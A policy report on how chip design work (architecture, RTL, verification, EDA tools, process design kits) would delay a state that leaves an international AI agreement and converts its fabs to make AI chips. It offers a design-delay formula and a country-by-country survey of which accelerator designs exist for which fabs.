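# Chip designs, design software and licensed blocks as a limit on AI chip breakout

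## How an AI chip gets from idea to factory, and why this matters if a state leaves an agreement

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a computer chip built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them at once, and only a few chip factories (fabs) in the world can make the best ones. For that reason, most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI rely on tracking the hardware. Inspectors would locate existing chips, monitor the fabs that make new ones, and follow each new chip to a data centre they can visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. A declared fab is one that the agreement's inspectors know about and monitor.

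*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include tracking of chip production, three include inspections inside fabs, and two include caps on how many chips the fabs may make. Koopmanschap and Barten think controls of this kind would be enough today, since in the worst case the parties could halt production at the handful of fabs that matter. That reasoning fits a state that stays in the agreement, but one that withdraws may send the inspectors home and keep the fab, its machines and its staff. The fab may have spent the previous years making phone processors or car electronics. Before it can make AI chips, it needs a finished AI chip design drawn for its own equipment. If the state has no such design, it will need time to make, adapt or acquire one.

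### Breakout time

Breakout time, an idea from nuclear inspections, is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Inspectors can estimate it from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that this estimate determines how often inspectors need to visit. If a state would need three months, inspectors who came once a year might find the work long finished, while monthly visits would leave other governments about two months to react.

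Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that the method carries over to AI, because nobody can predict well what a given amount of computing will produce. That worry is fair for AI models but has less force for chips, whose manufacture follows steps that companies have gone through many times. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use "breakout time" to mean the time from when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence until it succeeds. For a fab, it is more useful to define breakout narrowly, as a state's move from leaving an agreement to producing what the agreement limited, here AI chips.

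Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, a council that starts with the United States and China could cap yearly production of AI chips, so that no party builds up spare capacity for a "rapid breakout". A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. A state that did all this would have no advanced fab left to turn to AI chips. But Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and they cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. The more useful case to estimate is therefore a state that leaves and keeps its fabs.

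The notice period might also be much shorter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, so that a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips for a very large training run. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Whatever its length, the notice period does not stop design work. Designing a chip takes engineers, computers and software but no fab, so a state can continue while inspectors are still on site with the machines.

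Design work lengthens breakout time only if it finishes after the fab is ready. The design delay is the time a ready fab sits idle because the design is unfinished. Suppose a fab needs eight months to prepare for AI chips, and the design team, starting on the same day, needs fourteen. The design delay is then six months. If the team needed only seven months, the delay would be zero. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the path from first code to finished layout at 12 to 24 months for advanced chips. A state at the start of that path could therefore use up a year's notice and still have no design to manufacture, whereas a state with a finished layout for its own fab has no design delay. Most states of interest would fall somewhere in between, and estimating their delay requires knowing the steps in chip design.

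### From architecture to masks

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip's life into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. The stages that can keep a fab waiting run from architecture to mask making, and they are much the same in every country. They also overlap, and a fault at one stage often sends engineers back to an earlier one.

The first stage is architecture, in which designers decide what the chip will contain and how the parts connect, including how many matrix engines it has, how much memory is on the chip itself, and how wide the path is to the memory outside. In AI chips the outside memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia's H100, for example, has one large processor chip and six such stacks. This stage produces a block diagram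 that allots area and power to each part. Designers test alternatives in simulation, and they need only a rough idea from the fab of how much circuitry fits in a given space and how much power it draws.

Next, engineers write the logic description, called RTL (register transfer level). It describes how data moves between small on-chip stores (registers) at each tick of the chip's clock and what arithmetic happens on the way. RTL looks like a computer program, usually in a language called SystemVerilog, but it describes a circuit. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip (chips that combine many functions) is custom, and that the rest comes from earlier designs and from licensed design blocks, which are ready-made parts sold by specialist companies. The estimate covers such chips in general and may not hold for AI accelerators.

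Verification is the longest stage, taking 60 to 70% of design time according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Engineers have to show that the RTL does what the architecture calls for before anyone pays to make the chip. They simulate it with millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For the most critical parts, they use software that proves a property holds for every possible input. They also load the whole design onto emulators, machines that imitate the chip about a thousand times faster than software simulation, so that other teams can start an operating system on the design before the chip is made. When the tests have covered enough, managers freeze the RTL, and later changes need formal approval.

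Design work depends very little on a particular fab until synthesis, when software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The software picks the gates from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small ready-drawn circuits that the fab or a block vendor supplies for one process, meaning one factory's recipe for making chips. For the newest processes the catalogue has tens of thousands of entries, because each gate comes in many versions, and the faster ones leak more power. The software tries thousands of combinations to meet the targets for speed, area and power. A separate program then proves that the netlist does exactly what the RTL did.

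Placement and routing turn the netlist into a layout. Engineers first fix the outline of the chip and the positions of the large blocks. Software then places each gate, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and draws the wires. In a high-performance AI processor, the wires run through as many as 19 layers of metal. If a signal arrives too late, the software swaps or moves gates and repeats the process for dozens of rounds.

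Sign-off is the set of final checks that the fab requires before it accepts a layout. One group of checks covers timing and power under bad conditions, such as a slow batch of transistors, a low supply voltage or a hot chip. Each combination of conditions is called a "corner". Kundojjala and colleagues count five to seven corners for a 28-nanometre process and more than 20 for a 3-nanometre one. Another check compares the layout with the netlist. A third tests every shape against the fab's design rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires.

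The designers then hand the finished file, which describes every shape on every layer, to the fab. This step is called tape-out. Before anyone can print from the file, software distorts the shapes on purpose to cancel the blurring that light causes at this scale. A mask maker then produces the mask set, the plates carrying the patterns that the fab's machines project onto the silicon. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, and a chip may need more than one, since the first version rarely goes into production. A second tape-out to correct faults is called a respin. A small fix may need new masks for only a few metal layers, while a deeper one needs the full set.

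Wong and colleagues name the usual commercial tools for each of these steps, and the table lists them alongside what the fab must supply.

| Step | What comes out | Usual commercial software | What it needs from the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Block diagram with area and power budgets | Performance simulators | Rough density and power figures |
| Logic description | RTL code | Synopsys VC SpyGlass (code checker) | Almost nothing |
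| Verification | Frozen RTL | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium, Siemens Questa; emulators from Cadence and Synopsys | Almost nothing |
| Synthesis | Netlist of gates | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus | Standard cell library with speed and power data |
| Placement and routing | Layout | Synopsys IC Compiler II and Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | Cell outlines, data on the metal layers |
| Sign-off | Layout ready for tape-out | Synopsys PrimeTime, Cadence Tempus, Siemens Calibre | Complete rules and models for the process |
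| Masks | Mask set | Optical correction software | Data on the fab's printing equipment |

### The process design kit, and why a layout belongs to one process

The fab sends designers most of what is in the last column as a single package, the process design kit (PDK). It holds the outline of each standard cell, tables of how fast each cell switches at each corner, models of how the transistors behave, data for calculating the resistance of every wire, and the design rules, which for an advanced process can fill more than a thousand pages. It leaves out the recipe (the temperatures and chemicals), which the fab keeps secret. Fabs release the kit in versions. The earliest rest on simulation alone, version 0.5 adds data from the first test wafers, and designers use version 1.0 for production tape-outs. Intel took from September 2022 to July 2024 to bring the kit for its 18A process from version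 0.3 to 1.0.

If a state attempting a breakout has a fab that already makes chips for outside customers, it has a working process design kit for the process that fab uses, and nobody abroad can take the kit away. A fab with a new process, or one that has made only a few products of its own, may have a much less complete kit, and chip designers then have to wait for the process engineers to finish it.

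The kit also explains why one factory cannot simply print another factory's layout. A label like "7-nanometre" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) compares it today to 4G or 5G in mobile phones, which are names for generations. Two processes of the same generation can differ in the height of their cells, the spacing of their wires and the kinds of transistor they offer. Intel's 18A first came with three threshold-voltage options (settings that trade speed against leakage), while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, offers six or more. A layout that used all six would need transistors that Intel's fab could not make. Even if Intel could print every shape, the timing results would not be valid, because they were based on TSMC's measurements.

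Engineers call moving a chip to another process a port. They can reuse the RTL, but they must repeat everything from synthesis onwards with the new fab's cell library. Wong and colleagues describe the change of library as the first and most consequential step of a port, and the one that causes the most rework.

Licensed blocks also differ in whether they can move between processes. A soft block is RTL, which the buyer synthesises with the rest of the design and can use on any process. A hard block is a finished layout that works on only one process. Interface blocks, which connect the chip to its memory or to other chips, are typically part soft and part hard. The hard part sends and receives very fast electrical signals, so its behaviour depends on the exact shape of each transistor, and synthesis cannot produce it from a logic description. Synopsys, the largest vendor, had no blocks ready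 for Intel's 18A process when customers began to choose suppliers, and it lost early business to Cadence, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Vendors have far less reason to develop blocks for a fab that is under export controls and whose process few foreign customers use than they do for Intel.

### Three vendors and a chain of tools

Chip design software is called electronic design automation, or EDA. Three companies dominate the market: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, which the German group Siemens bought in 2017. Their customers mostly run the tools with licence keys, which are codes that expire on a set date.

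Estimates of the combined market share of Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens differ, probably because they define the market differently. Kundojjala and colleagues put it at over 85% in 2025, or about $16 billion of an $18 billion market. The market researcher TrendForce forecast 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens in the same year, or 75% in total. The industry's revenue was $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to its own statistics in SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026). Four such quarters would total nearly $22 billion, and $16 billion is about 73% of that. About 75% is therefore the safer figure for the industry as a whole.

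The shares for single tools matter more for estimating delay, though, and they are higher. Kundojjala and colleagues put Synopsys's market share at about 85% for synthesis and more than 90% for timing sign-off, and Siemens's at over 85% for design-rule checking. No company outside the three has more than 5% in any core category. These figures are worldwide, and a country that has spent years building its own tools will have a different mix.

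High shares matter more because a design team usually cannot replace one tool and leave the rest of its work alone. Each step takes the previous step's output as its input. If a team replaces its synthesis software halfway through a project, the new program will choose somewhat different gates for the same RTL. Those gates take up different space, so the placement changes. This changes the wire lengths and signal timing, which voids every sign-off result obtained so far. Losing a tool near the end of the chain should cause less rework. With a new rule checker, the team keeps its layout and repeats only that check, unless the new checker finds faults that require changes to earlier steps.

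TSMC, Samsung and Intel accept a layout only if it passes checks in Siemens's Calibre software, and fabs work with the software vendors on the design kit for about two years before production starts. A state that owns its fab could drop such a requirement immediately. It would still need rule files for the new checker, and it would have to compare the checker's results with real chips before trusting them, since a missed error can make a mask set unusable.

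If a state loses access to a design tool, how much of its work it can still use depends on how far the project has progressed. Frozen RTL is text in a standard language that other programs can read. A signed-off layout is a file in a standard format, and the fab needs nothing more from the designers to order masks. A half-routed layout is much less useful because it is stored in one vendor's working files, so the team may have to start again from the RTL. Two states with the same engineers and the same fab could therefore be delayed by very different amounts of time by the same cut-off.

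## Choosing the chip, the factory and the starting point for an estimate

An estimate of how long unfinished design work would delay a breakout depends on what chip the state needs, which process would make it, and when the designers start work. Changing these assumptions can reduce the estimated delay from a year to zero.

### How good the chip has to be

The common unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define it in their draft treaty as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same.

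Estimates that count raw operations depend heavily on the number format. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China if no US chips reached China. The range is wide because IFP counts Nvidia's Blackwell chips at either 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

A 7-nanometre-class chip is well behind the leaders. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, compared Nvidia's chips with the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip from China's Huawei in 2025. The 910C puts two processors in one package. Its specifications are close to those of Nvidia's H100, though McGuire expects it to perform worse in practice. Nvidia's best chip at the time was about four times as powerful as the 910C. On the two companies' roadmaps, the gap grows to 26 times in 2027,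 which McGuire thinks is because Huawei is stuck at about 7 nanometres.

Whether that gap matters depends on the state's aim. To equal Nvidia's expected output in 2027, Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips, which McGuire considers impossible. A state leaving an agreement might want only enough chips for one forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most their draft allows for one run. At the same speed per chip, a run a hundred times larger would take about 13,000 H100s for 90 days. The largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

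The table shows how many chips the larger run would take at different chip strengths. It assumes that the fab makes 200,000 chips a year, the US Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, and that chips lose no performance when they work together.

| Chip's speed compared with an H100 | Chips for the run | Months of production |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Nvidia's best in 2025) | 3,250 | 0.2 |
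| Equal | 13,000 | 0.8 |
| One quarter | 52,000 | 3 |
| One twentieth | 260,000 | 16 |

If the state could spend six months making chips before the run, the weakest useful chip would be about an eighth as fast as an H100, with a TPP of roughly 2,000. At 600,000 chips a year, which Bloomberg reported as Huawei's planned output for 2026, a chip a twentieth as fast as an H100 would be enough. The assessor therefore recalculates the threshold for a useful breakout chip for each fab, using the size of the run, the rate of production and the time available.

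Weaker chips can replace stronger ones only if the state can connect and power them all. McGuire says that US government analysts assumed in 2024 that China could pool its chips without loss, partly because any loss was hard to model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that even training spread over several data centres would lose little efficiency, which they call a pessimistic assumption. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. These are cautious planning assumptions, and real losses could be larger. Slow memory would also keep a chip below its rated speed, although Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than the rate of operations.

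Production is even harder to estimate than speed. McGuire multiplies the share of chips that come out of the fab working, the share that survive packaging, and the share of the fab's capacity that goes to AI chips. With optimistic figures (30%, 75% and 50%), about 11% of the chips the fab could print end up as working AI chips. With pessimistic ones (10%, 50% and 25%), just over 1% do. This ninefold difference is larger than the fourfold gap in speed between the best Chinese and American chips in 2025. In a breakout, the state could also stop making phone processors and use the whole fab for AI chips, which would double the optimistic estimate and quadruple the pessimistic one.

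An assessor who wants to avoid underestimating the state should set the threshold low. A low threshold admits older and simpler designs, which the state is more likely to have already, so it shortens the estimated delay.

### Which process the fab runs

A layout works on only one process, so the assessor needs to know exactly which processes the declared fab runs. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made Huawei's AI processors on two processes, N+2 (about 7 nanometres) and N+3 (about 6 nanometres), according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A state with a finished layout for N+2 would still need a separate one for N+3.

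The fab's current products also matter, because chip design is most likely to be the bottleneck in the fabs closest to breakout. SMIC uses its 7-nanometre-class technology for both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B AI chip. A fab that makes phone processors on such a process already has most of what it needs to print AI chips, so it would be ready early, and any unfinished design work would delay it. A fab that makes car chips on a much older process might need new machines first, and the designers could well finish before those machines were running.

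A fab can still be a candidate without the newest machines. SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass. According to the think tank AEI, older machines can make such chips by printing a layer in several passes, at a higher cost and with more faulty chips.

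The boundary of the fab can be unclear too. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them on an automated track. They work as one factory, but US regulators treat them as two. If the drafters of an agreement made the same mistake, a declared building might depend on processes next door that inspectors never saw.

### When the designers start

Design could start when the state withdraws, when it gives notice, or secretly before either. The head start is the number of months of design work done before the factory begins converting.

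If the designers wait for withdrawal, the head start is zero. If they start when the state gives notice, and inspectors keep the fab from converting until the notice period ends, the head start equals the notice period. That would be 12 months under the draft by Scher and colleagues and four under Finke's proposal. Finke did not consider chip design in choosing four months, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

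Secret work is the hardest to estimate. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that early non-proliferation inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Other governments discovered all of these hidden programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. Chip design should be easier to hide than uranium enrichment because it needs no fab. The assessor should therefore try several values for the head start, including one long enough for the design to be complete.

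The state may not need to hide anything, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track the chips. A party with such a factory would have a current, tested design on the day it left the agreement.

### Readiness levels

How much work remains depends on what the state has when the designers start. The following scale has five levels.

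| Level | What the state has | What remains before the factory can order masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No design | Everything, from architecture to sign-off |
| 1 | A verified logic description | Synthesis, layout and sign-off for the declared fab |
| 2 | A chip already made in another factory's process | The same steps as at level 1, with logic that has worked in a real chip |
| 3 | A layout signed off for the declared fab but never made | Nothing, though the first chips may show faults that need a respin |
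| 4 | A chip already made in the declared fab | Nothing, and the old masks may still be usable |

A level describes one design in one process. The same chip can be at level 4 for N+2 and level 2 for N+3. If the state has several designs that meet the performance threshold, the assessor should use the one with the least work left. A phone processor already in production does not put a state at level 4 unless it is fast enough to be useful for AI.

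The largest step is from level 0 to level 1, because it includes verification, the longest stage of design. Much the same layout work remains at levels 1 and 2, but at level 2 engineers have already found the logic faults that show up only in a finished chip, and programmers have had a real chip to write software for. A state that has bought or smuggled the chips is not at level 2 unless it also holds the design files.

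### The design-delay formula

Let Td be the months of design work that remain when the designers start, H the head start, and Tf the months the factory needs before it can take masks. The design delay D is

D = max(0, Td − H − Tf)

Converting a factory and designing a chip are mostly jobs for different people in different places, so they can happen at the same time. The factory can order masks once both are finished, so the order date depends on whichever finishes later. Adding the two durations would count the overlapping months twice.

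Suppose the design needs 18 months, the designers start three months before the conversion, and the factory needs nine months. Fifteen months of design work remain when the conversion begins. The factory is ready after nine months and waits six more for the design, so D = 18 − 3 − 9 = 6, and the state orders its masks in month 15. Adding the remaining 15 months to the factory's nine would wrongly put the order in month 24, because the design work and the conversion happen at the same time.

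With a 12-month head start, the same design would be ready after six months and would cause no delay. A longer head start would not help the state, because the date would then depend on the factory.

D is different from breakout time. If the factory in the example needed only five months, D would rise from six months to ten, but the state would still order masks in month 15. Tf + D, the time until the state orders masks, is the figure to compare with other governments' response time.

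Using the average design time can also understate the delay. Suppose the head start is three months, the factory needs nine, and the design is equally likely to need eight months or 16. The delay is then either zero or four months, two on average, but putting the average design time of 12 months into the formula gives zero. An assessor who is unsure about Td should work out the delay for each plausible value and average the results.

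The formula assumes that the two jobs do not slow each other, but they can. The engineers who measure the factory's transistors and write its design kit also help the chip designers when a layout fails its checks, so in a country with few such engineers, each job slows the other. In the extreme case, where the same people had to finish the conversion before returning to the design, the month-24 answer would be right.

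If the factory is introducing a new process, its process files (the rules and transistor data) keep changing during the conversion, and sign-off has to use the final version. If the factory in the example settles its files in month eight and sign-off then takes four months, masks cannot start before month 12, so D is at least three months however early the design team began. A factory that keeps its existing process avoids this problem.

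A small secret team also gets less done in a month than a full one, so H should count months of full-team work. The formula covers work only up to the masks, so it leaves out the later steps of making the first wafers, correcting faults and adding the memory.

### What published breakout estimates count

Several authors have estimated how long a state would need to break out of an AI agreement, but most of their figures do not measure how long a fab would wait for a chip design.

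Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries and how long each has to respond if the other secretly resumes. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth its monitoring costs only while that window is longer than 6.89 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up more quickly the longer the pause lasts, and the window becomes too short after about 19 months. The numbers, which Gan describes as illustrative, assume that computing power doubles every six months, with no separate stage for chip design. The cheater also uses chips it already has, so a design delay would give other governments no extra time.

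The design delay matters when the state cannot get existing chips. Scher and colleagues think that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if the parties had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. They give no separate figure for design, but even a slow design project would fit within a decade, so design would probably add no delay in that case.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a joint US-Chinese agreement. According to that summary, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is also about existing chips. The website If Anyone Builds It comes closer to the question of a secret fab. It describes the AI chip supply chain as "hard to clandestinely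 replicate", but doesn't estimate how long replicating it would take.

McGuire's production figures in ChinaTalk are the most useful for a declared fab because they start from the factory's output. They account for faulty chips, packaging losses and competing products, but not design time, since McGuire thinks that for Huawei "designing chips is not a problem". That is a fair assumption for a company already producing AI chips, but for a state at level 0 it would leave out the 12 to 24 months that an advanced chip normally takes to design.

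## Which AI chip designs a state already has

In late 2026, China, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea are producing AI chips in factories on their own soil, so a breakout using those factories would start with no design delay. Japan, India and the European countries have people who can design accelerators, but public information doesn't show an AI chip designed for an advanced factory at home. China is the best documented case, because Huawei announces its chips years ahead and outside analysts estimate how many it makes.

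### Huawei's Ascend chips

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, in 2019, and Huawei moved the line to SMIC after US sanctions ended that arrangement. Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the 910C. The 950 followed in 2026, in two versions with the same processors but different memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the speeds in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote on Huawei's plans up to 2028, and the launch dates for the 960 in *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

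| Chip | Launch | Process | Speed compared with an H100 | Chips in 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | SMIC N+2, but many processors came from TSMC | 0.8 | 430,000 | 4 for N+2 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 0.5 | 750,000 | 4 for N+3 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 0.5 | 320,000 | 4 for N+3 |
| 960 | 2027 (planned) | SMIC N+3 | 1 | None | 3 or 4 for N+3 |
| 970 | Late 2028 (planned) | Probably SMIC N+4 | 2 | None | 0 or 1 for N+4 |

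The speeds are ratios of peak operations per second. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a 950 performs 1,000 trillion, about half as many. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. Huawei's system of 384 such chips reaches 300,000 trillion operations per second, or 781 trillion per chip, compared with 989 trillion for an H100.

Both chips are well above the threshold worked out earlier, a TPP of about 2,000 for a state with six months to stockpile. The 950 has a TPP of 8,000. Epoch AI equates Huawei's 2026 output to 880,000 H100s, so a training run that needs 13,000 H100s for 90 days would require less than a week of production. However, Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

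Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is four times the US Commerce Department's 200,000. Part of the gap may come from stockpiled parts, since Epoch AI counts finished chips, many of which contained processors made by TSMC. Huawei's statements fit the higher figure better. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, which would be about 384,000 chips if each system were full.

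The TSMC parts also make the 910C's readiness level harder to judge. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC processors inside, so that chip is not evidence of what SMIC can make. Each 910C contains two 910B processors, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that outsiders do not know how many 910B processors SMIC made. Level 4 requires only that SMIC has made the processor, which it has, so the 910C stays at level 4 for N+2 even if SMIC's share was small. The 950 is better evidence of SMIC's ability, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely on SMIC for much more of it.

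A design can be at level 4 and still suit the factory badly. Each processor in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, and Huawei cut this to about 400 for the 950, probably to get more working chips from SMIC. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of good processors is

Y = e^(−dA)

where A is the processor's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI supposes, as an illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. That gives d = 0.26 per square centimetre, and so Y is about 18% for a 910C processor and 35% for a 950 processor. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller ones, so it produces 3.3 times as many that work. Even though each 950 is slower, a wafer of them would deliver about twice the computing power. The calculation assumes equal defect rates on N+2 and N+3, which may flatter the newer process.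 An assessor who finds two designs at level 4 should expect the state to print the one that gives more computing per wafer.

The 960 is probably almost as ready. Xu's 2025 roadmap scheduled it for the end of 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch the first version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of that year. Wafers take months to make, so Huawei almost certainly has the masks already.

Huawei is further behind in chip manufacturing than in chip design. According to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report from Taiwan, Huawei admits it can't make enough chips even for customers in China. The company has also cut the planned size of its 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Outside experts blame the cut on shortages of factory capacity and memory.

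### China's other designers

By July 2026, Chinese companies supplied more than half of the AI chips sold in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei's smaller rivals rarely disclose who makes their chips, partly because naming a supplier can bring sanctions on that supplier. The levels below are therefore inferences from sanctions, company statements and earlier products.

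| Designer | AI chips | Where they come from | Likely level for a Chinese factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590, roughly a third of an H100 | Probably SMIC; under US sanctions since 2022 | 4 |
| Hygon | Accelerators sold alongside its server processors | Probably SMIC; under US sanctions since 2019 | 4 |
| Moore Threads | Graphics processors that also run AI | Undisclosed; under US sanctions since 2023 | 2 to 4 |
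| Biren | Graphics processors for data centres | First TSMC, now a Chinese factory by its own account | 4 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Chips mainly for Alibaba's own cloud | First TSMC, later probably a Chinese factory | 2 to 4 |
| Baidu (Kunlun) | P800, roughly a third of an H100 | Samsung made the first generation | 2 to 4 |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. If so, the other companies together would make about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. If Huawei is one of their 15 chipmakers, the other 14 would average about 16,000 H100-equivalents a year each, which is still enough for the 13,000-chip run. The real split is less even, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei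 and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate.

Some of these chips were made abroad until recently. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were using Samsung and TSMC when the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is controlled if its designer lacks US approval, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. A design that exists only for a Samsung process is at level 2 for SMIC, however many chips its designer has sold.

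The designers' replies to the rule show that their positions differ. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), Biren already buys manufacturing and packaging from Chinese suppliers. Enflame is working with Chinese partners to develop chips, which suggests a lower level. Iluvatar CoreX mentions close partnerships with Chinese suppliers but doesn't say what those suppliers make. All three companies had worried investors, so an assessor should look for a chip on sale that contains a Chinese-made processor before accepting level 4.

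For China as a whole, the delay depends on the design that needs the least further work, so these companies barely change the estimate while SMIC can make the 950. They would matter more if an agreement closed SMIC's advanced lines but left another Chinese manufacturer's open, because no Ascend chip would be above level 2 at a factory with a different process, while a smaller company's chip might already be in production there.

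### Designers without factories, and factories without accelerators

The United States has the most AI chip designs but manufactures few of them at home. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips. AMD, Google and Amazon also rely mainly on TSMC. However, TSMC's factory in Arizona began making processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, so Blackwell is at level 4 there. Intel has its own advanced factories but had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator, so Gaudi 3 is at level 2 for an Intel factory. Nvidia's and AMD's designs are also at level 2 for an Intel factory if the government can obtain their files.

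In Taiwan, TSMC holds the masks and signed-off layouts for most of the world's strongest AI chips, but foreign companies own the designs. A government that had just left an agreement might disregard those property rights, so it is safer to base a readiness level on what a state possesses than on what it legally owns. TSMC could keep making the chips, but it would lack much of the RTL and software, so it would struggle to change them or use them fully.

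In South Korea, Samsung makes the Rebel-Quad for the local company Rebellions on a 4-nanometre process. The chip's specifications roughly match those of Nvidia's H100. Samsung and SK Hynix also make high-bandwidth memory. Rebel-Quad volumes are far below Nvidia's, but a breakout needs thousands of chips rather than millions.

Japan's Preferred Networks designs AI chips and has had TSMC make them. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, plans to start volume production on a 2-nanometre process in 2027. Japan's designs are at level 2 at best until someone designs an accelerator for that process.

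Europe has small accelerator companies, such as Axelera in the Netherlands, that depend on foreign factories. Intel's plant in Ireland makes PC and server processors on one of Intel's advanced processes. But Ireland has no accelerator of its own, so it would have to get the whole design from elsewhere or develop one from scratch.

India has a large number of chip engineers, many of them working for foreign companies, but no advanced factory. The plant the Tata group is building in Gujarat is for 28-nanometre and older processes. If India needed several years to build and equip an advanced factory, it could probably finish a chip design from scratch in that time, so design would add no delay.

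| Place | Advanced factory at home | Best design for that factory | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | SMIC | Ascend 950 | 4 |
| United States | TSMC Arizona | Nvidia Blackwell | 4 |
| United States | Intel | Gaudi 3 and other chips made at TSMC | 2 |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Foreign customers' chips | 4, if possession counts |
| South Korea | Samsung | Rebel-Quad | 4 |
| Japan | Rapidus (not yet in volume production) | Preferred Networks' chips | 2 |
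| Ireland | Intel | None | 0 |
| India | None | None | 0 |

### What a production-ready package contains

A layout file is enough to order masks, but a factory needs several other things to turn wafers into working AI chips. In normal production, these are spread across the designer, the factory and the packaging firm. If a state has only the layout, or has let the rest lapse, each missing item causes a problem at a different stage of production.

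| Item | What it does | When its absence causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, or the corrected file for making them | Print the layout | Before the first wafer |
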